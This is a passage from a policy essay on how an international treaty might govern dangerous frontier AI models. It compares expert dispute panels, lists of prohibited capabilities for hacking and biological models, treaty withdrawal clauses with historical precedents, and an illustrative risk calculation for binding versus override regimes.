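An expert panel, appointed before any dispute arose, would take the decision away from governments that compete with the agency. The home state would lose the final decision but gain some protection against a hostile vote. Small countries would also benefit, because they could win with a good argument even if they had few allies.

The panel would have to be much faster than the WTO's. Ukraine began its case against Russia in September 2016 and got a ruling in April 2019, almost 31 months later. Trade rules did not require Russia to lift its restrictions in the meantime. If a state had to wait that long to deploy a frontier model, the model would be obsolete by the time it was approved. Without a requirement to wait, the state would be using the model long before the ruling. A standing panel might decide within 30 days if its members already had security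 clearances. But the home state would presumably issue those clearances, so it could shape the panel by denying them to experts it disliked.

Governments could also obstruct appointments, as the United States did with the Appellate Body. A treaty could reduce this risk by keeping panel members in office until someone replaced them, and by letting an outside official fill a vacancy. In Ukraine's case, the WTO's Director-General chose the three panellists at Ukraine's request. These measures would keep the panel working but would not make a powerful state obey it. The American response to five unfavourable rulings suggests that the agency's government might reject the panel's decision too.

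### If the answer depends on the hazard

Negotiators could instead forbid a short list of capabilities outright and leave decisions about all other models to national governments. States would know most of the limits in advance and keep control of ordinary military AI, while other countries would have some protection against the worst hazards. Governments would have less to debate under time pressure because they would already have agreed on the list. Someone would still have to judge whether a planned model would have a listed capability, which is hard to do before training.

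Rivals would have less opportunity to target one state, since each prohibition would apply to every member. They would fight over the wording instead. A government might press to prohibit whatever its competitors did best, or block an addition that would cover its own project. If an update were blocked, two-thirds of the members could be allowed to add the item for six months while negotiations continued.

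The agency's case would also depend on the list's wording. A list that copied OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for hacking would forbid the agency's model, but also Astra, which OpenAI has already released with protections. A narrower entry might cover only models that can spread through networks and disable essential services without human direction. The agency could say that its model would stay on an isolated network and do neither. But the same weights might be able to do both if someone connected them to the internet, so the entry would have to describe what the model can do, regardless of how its owner plans to use it.

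### Do hacking and biology deserve different rules?

The case for an absolute refusal is stronger for biological weapons than for hacking tools, because only biological weapons are illegal. If an international body refused a model whose only use was to design biological weapons, the state would lose nothing it was entitled to. Refusing the agency's flaw-finding model would take away something that governments consider a normal part of intelligence work.

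The Biological Weapons Convention permits protective work, such as recognising engineered viruses and assessing threats, and this weakens the legal argument. An absolute refusal based on capability would forbid some lawful work, so negotiators would have to justify it by the danger.

Legality is also a poor guide to danger. A model that could shut down power grids across a continent might kill many people without breaking any weapons ban, while an illegal toxin might threaten only a few.

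Containment is a better reason to set different rules for hacking models and models that design pandemic viruses. Limits on outgoing data can slow the theft of a hacking model's weights but would not stop a short virus design from leaking, and repairing software is faster than making a vaccine. A conditional override depends on containment, so it suits the agency's hacking model better than a virus-design model.

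But the division should depend on what each model could do, rather than putting all of biology on the forbidden list and all hacking under national control. Most biological models, including many that help to design vaccines, could stay under national control. The list might include only those that could replace the scarce experts needed for a novel weapon on the scale of a pandemic. A hacking model that could spread by itself and cause comparable damage would belong on the same list, because no promise about its use would contain it once it escaped.

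Governments might also give up less than it seems by accepting an absolute refusal in biology. A pandemic would probably reach the home state too, so its own regulator would often refuse the same model. The prohibition would then mainly reassure each government that its rivals had stopped as well.

### What if the state leaves?

A state that dislikes a decision can usually leave the treaty, whichever rule the treaty uses. Many arms control agreements let a member withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have endangered its supreme interests. The member has to explain those events but doesn't need permission to leave. Finke (2026) compares these clauses in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* and proposes one for AI.

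| Agreement | Notice | Reasons required? | Withdrawals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 3 months | yes | North Korea, in 2003 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 6 months | yes | United States, in 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 3 months | yes | none |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | 12 months | yes, and not during an armed conflict | none |
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | 2 years | no | Japan |
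| Draft superintelligence treaty | 12 months | yes | proposed only |
| Finke's AI agreement | 4 months | yes | proposed only |

North Korea gave notice in March 1993 that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, suspended its withdrawal just before the three-month notice period ended, and left ten years later. Many members still do not accept that it left lawfully, but their objections did not prevent it from testing a nuclear weapon in 2006.

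Finke's proposal concerns an agreement among NATO members and China to cap the computing power used in training. Suppose a country outside the agreement gets enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts to build a data centre for them. The members would want to be free of the cap before that country caught up. The fastest plan for a very large data centre allows 12 months, but one developer has built a frontier facility in about four. Finke therefore recommends four months' notice. In a sample of 86 international agreements, only 28% of the notice periods were that short or shorter.

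This reasoning addresses the threat from an outsider, but members also need protection against a member that leaves. The agency's government would probably have a data centre already, so it could write its code and gather its data during the notice period and start training as soon as it ended. If training took 90 days, it would have its model about seven months after giving notice. The other members would have that long to strengthen their networks, negotiate or prepare projects of their own, and they might reasonably prefer the 12 months in the draft treaty.

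A longer period would be safer if members could tell in advance that an outsider was going to build a data centre. Finke acknowledges that the four-month figure assumes that members can't reliably predict or prevent such a build-up and that construction times stay the same. If no outsider could develop frontier AI, Finke would drop the withdrawal clause. Under the general law of treaties, a state normally cannot leave an agreement that has no such clause, unless the members intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. Finke supports dropping the clause by citing the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty, but that treaty let any member end it without giving a reason, and Japan ended it.

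The notice period would still discourage the agency's government from leaving over a single refusal. Its rivals could give notice on the same day, and all of them would then be free to train the same kind of model. If the government left to gain a few months' advantage, it could lose much of that advantage while it waited.

A state can also stop cooperating without formally withdrawing, so a withdrawal clause doesn't guarantee the other members a warning. Wasil and colleagues note that Russia halted inspections under New START, its last nuclear arms treaty with the United States, in August 2022 and suspended its participation the following February. When the United States abandoned the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran in 2018, Iran at first kept to the deal's limits but gradually exceeded them as American sanctions increased.

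### Participation or binding force?

Negotiators face the objection that a binding international refusal would keep the major powers from joining, and the opposing objection that a regime those powers can override controls nothing important.

There is good evidence for the first objection. In its 2026 paper, the United States told the WTO that no member would, or should, withdraw a measure it considers essential to its security. A government that refuses to let trade judges review its steel tariffs is unlikely to let a foreign board cancel an intelligence project. None of the weapons treaties described so far gives an international body binding power to refuse a major power's own military project in advance. An agreement without the leading AI states would also achieve little. Scher and colleagues, who favour strict limits, estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company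 might catch up in about six months. They therefore think an agreement must accommodate the strategic interests of both countries.

The second objection is also strong, because a government would use its override for the projects it wants most, and those may be the most dangerous. Trade law offers only partial reassurance. For decades governments avoided formal disputes over Article XXI, although the United States and others insisted that each state could judge for itself. They may have held back because their trading partners could then use the same excuse. But a tariff is public, so the countries it hurts can retaliate, while they could not respond to a training run they didn't know about.

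Governments may accept tighter limits when they are frightened enough. Finke argues that fear of nuclear war led states to accept IAEA inspections that they might otherwise have rejected as expensive or intrusive. This precedent supports binding limits on a few extreme hazards. It is weaker evidence that a major power would give up its best hacking model, because the most intrusive nuclear inspections apply to countries without nuclear weapons.

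The conditions on an override may matter more than who has the final word, as a simple example suggests. Suppose governments want to start ten dangerous projects in a year. Each has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, or 0.8% with inspected containment, as in the earlier example. If the regime is binding, only the states behind two of the projects join, and it stops both. If the regime allows an override, every state joins, and three of the ten projects stop after a refusal.

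| Regime | Projects that go ahead | Risk from each | Expected catastrophes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding refusal, most major powers outside | 8 | 2% | 0.16 |
| Free override, every state inside | 7 | 2% | 0.14 |
| Override with inspected containment, every state inside | 7 | 0.8% | 0.056 |
| Binding refusal, every state inside | 0 | none | 0 |

The free override is barely better than the binding regime that most major powers avoid, and it would be worse if nobody stopped after a refusal. Even if all ten projects went ahead, the conditional override would have the lower risk, at 0.08. A binding regime would have to attract the states behind at least eight of the ten projects to do better than the 0.056 in the table.

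These numbers are invented, and the comparison depends heavily on whether the inspections work. If a state could accept the conditions and then ignore them, its projects would carry the full 2% risk, and the conditional override would be no safer than an unconditional one.
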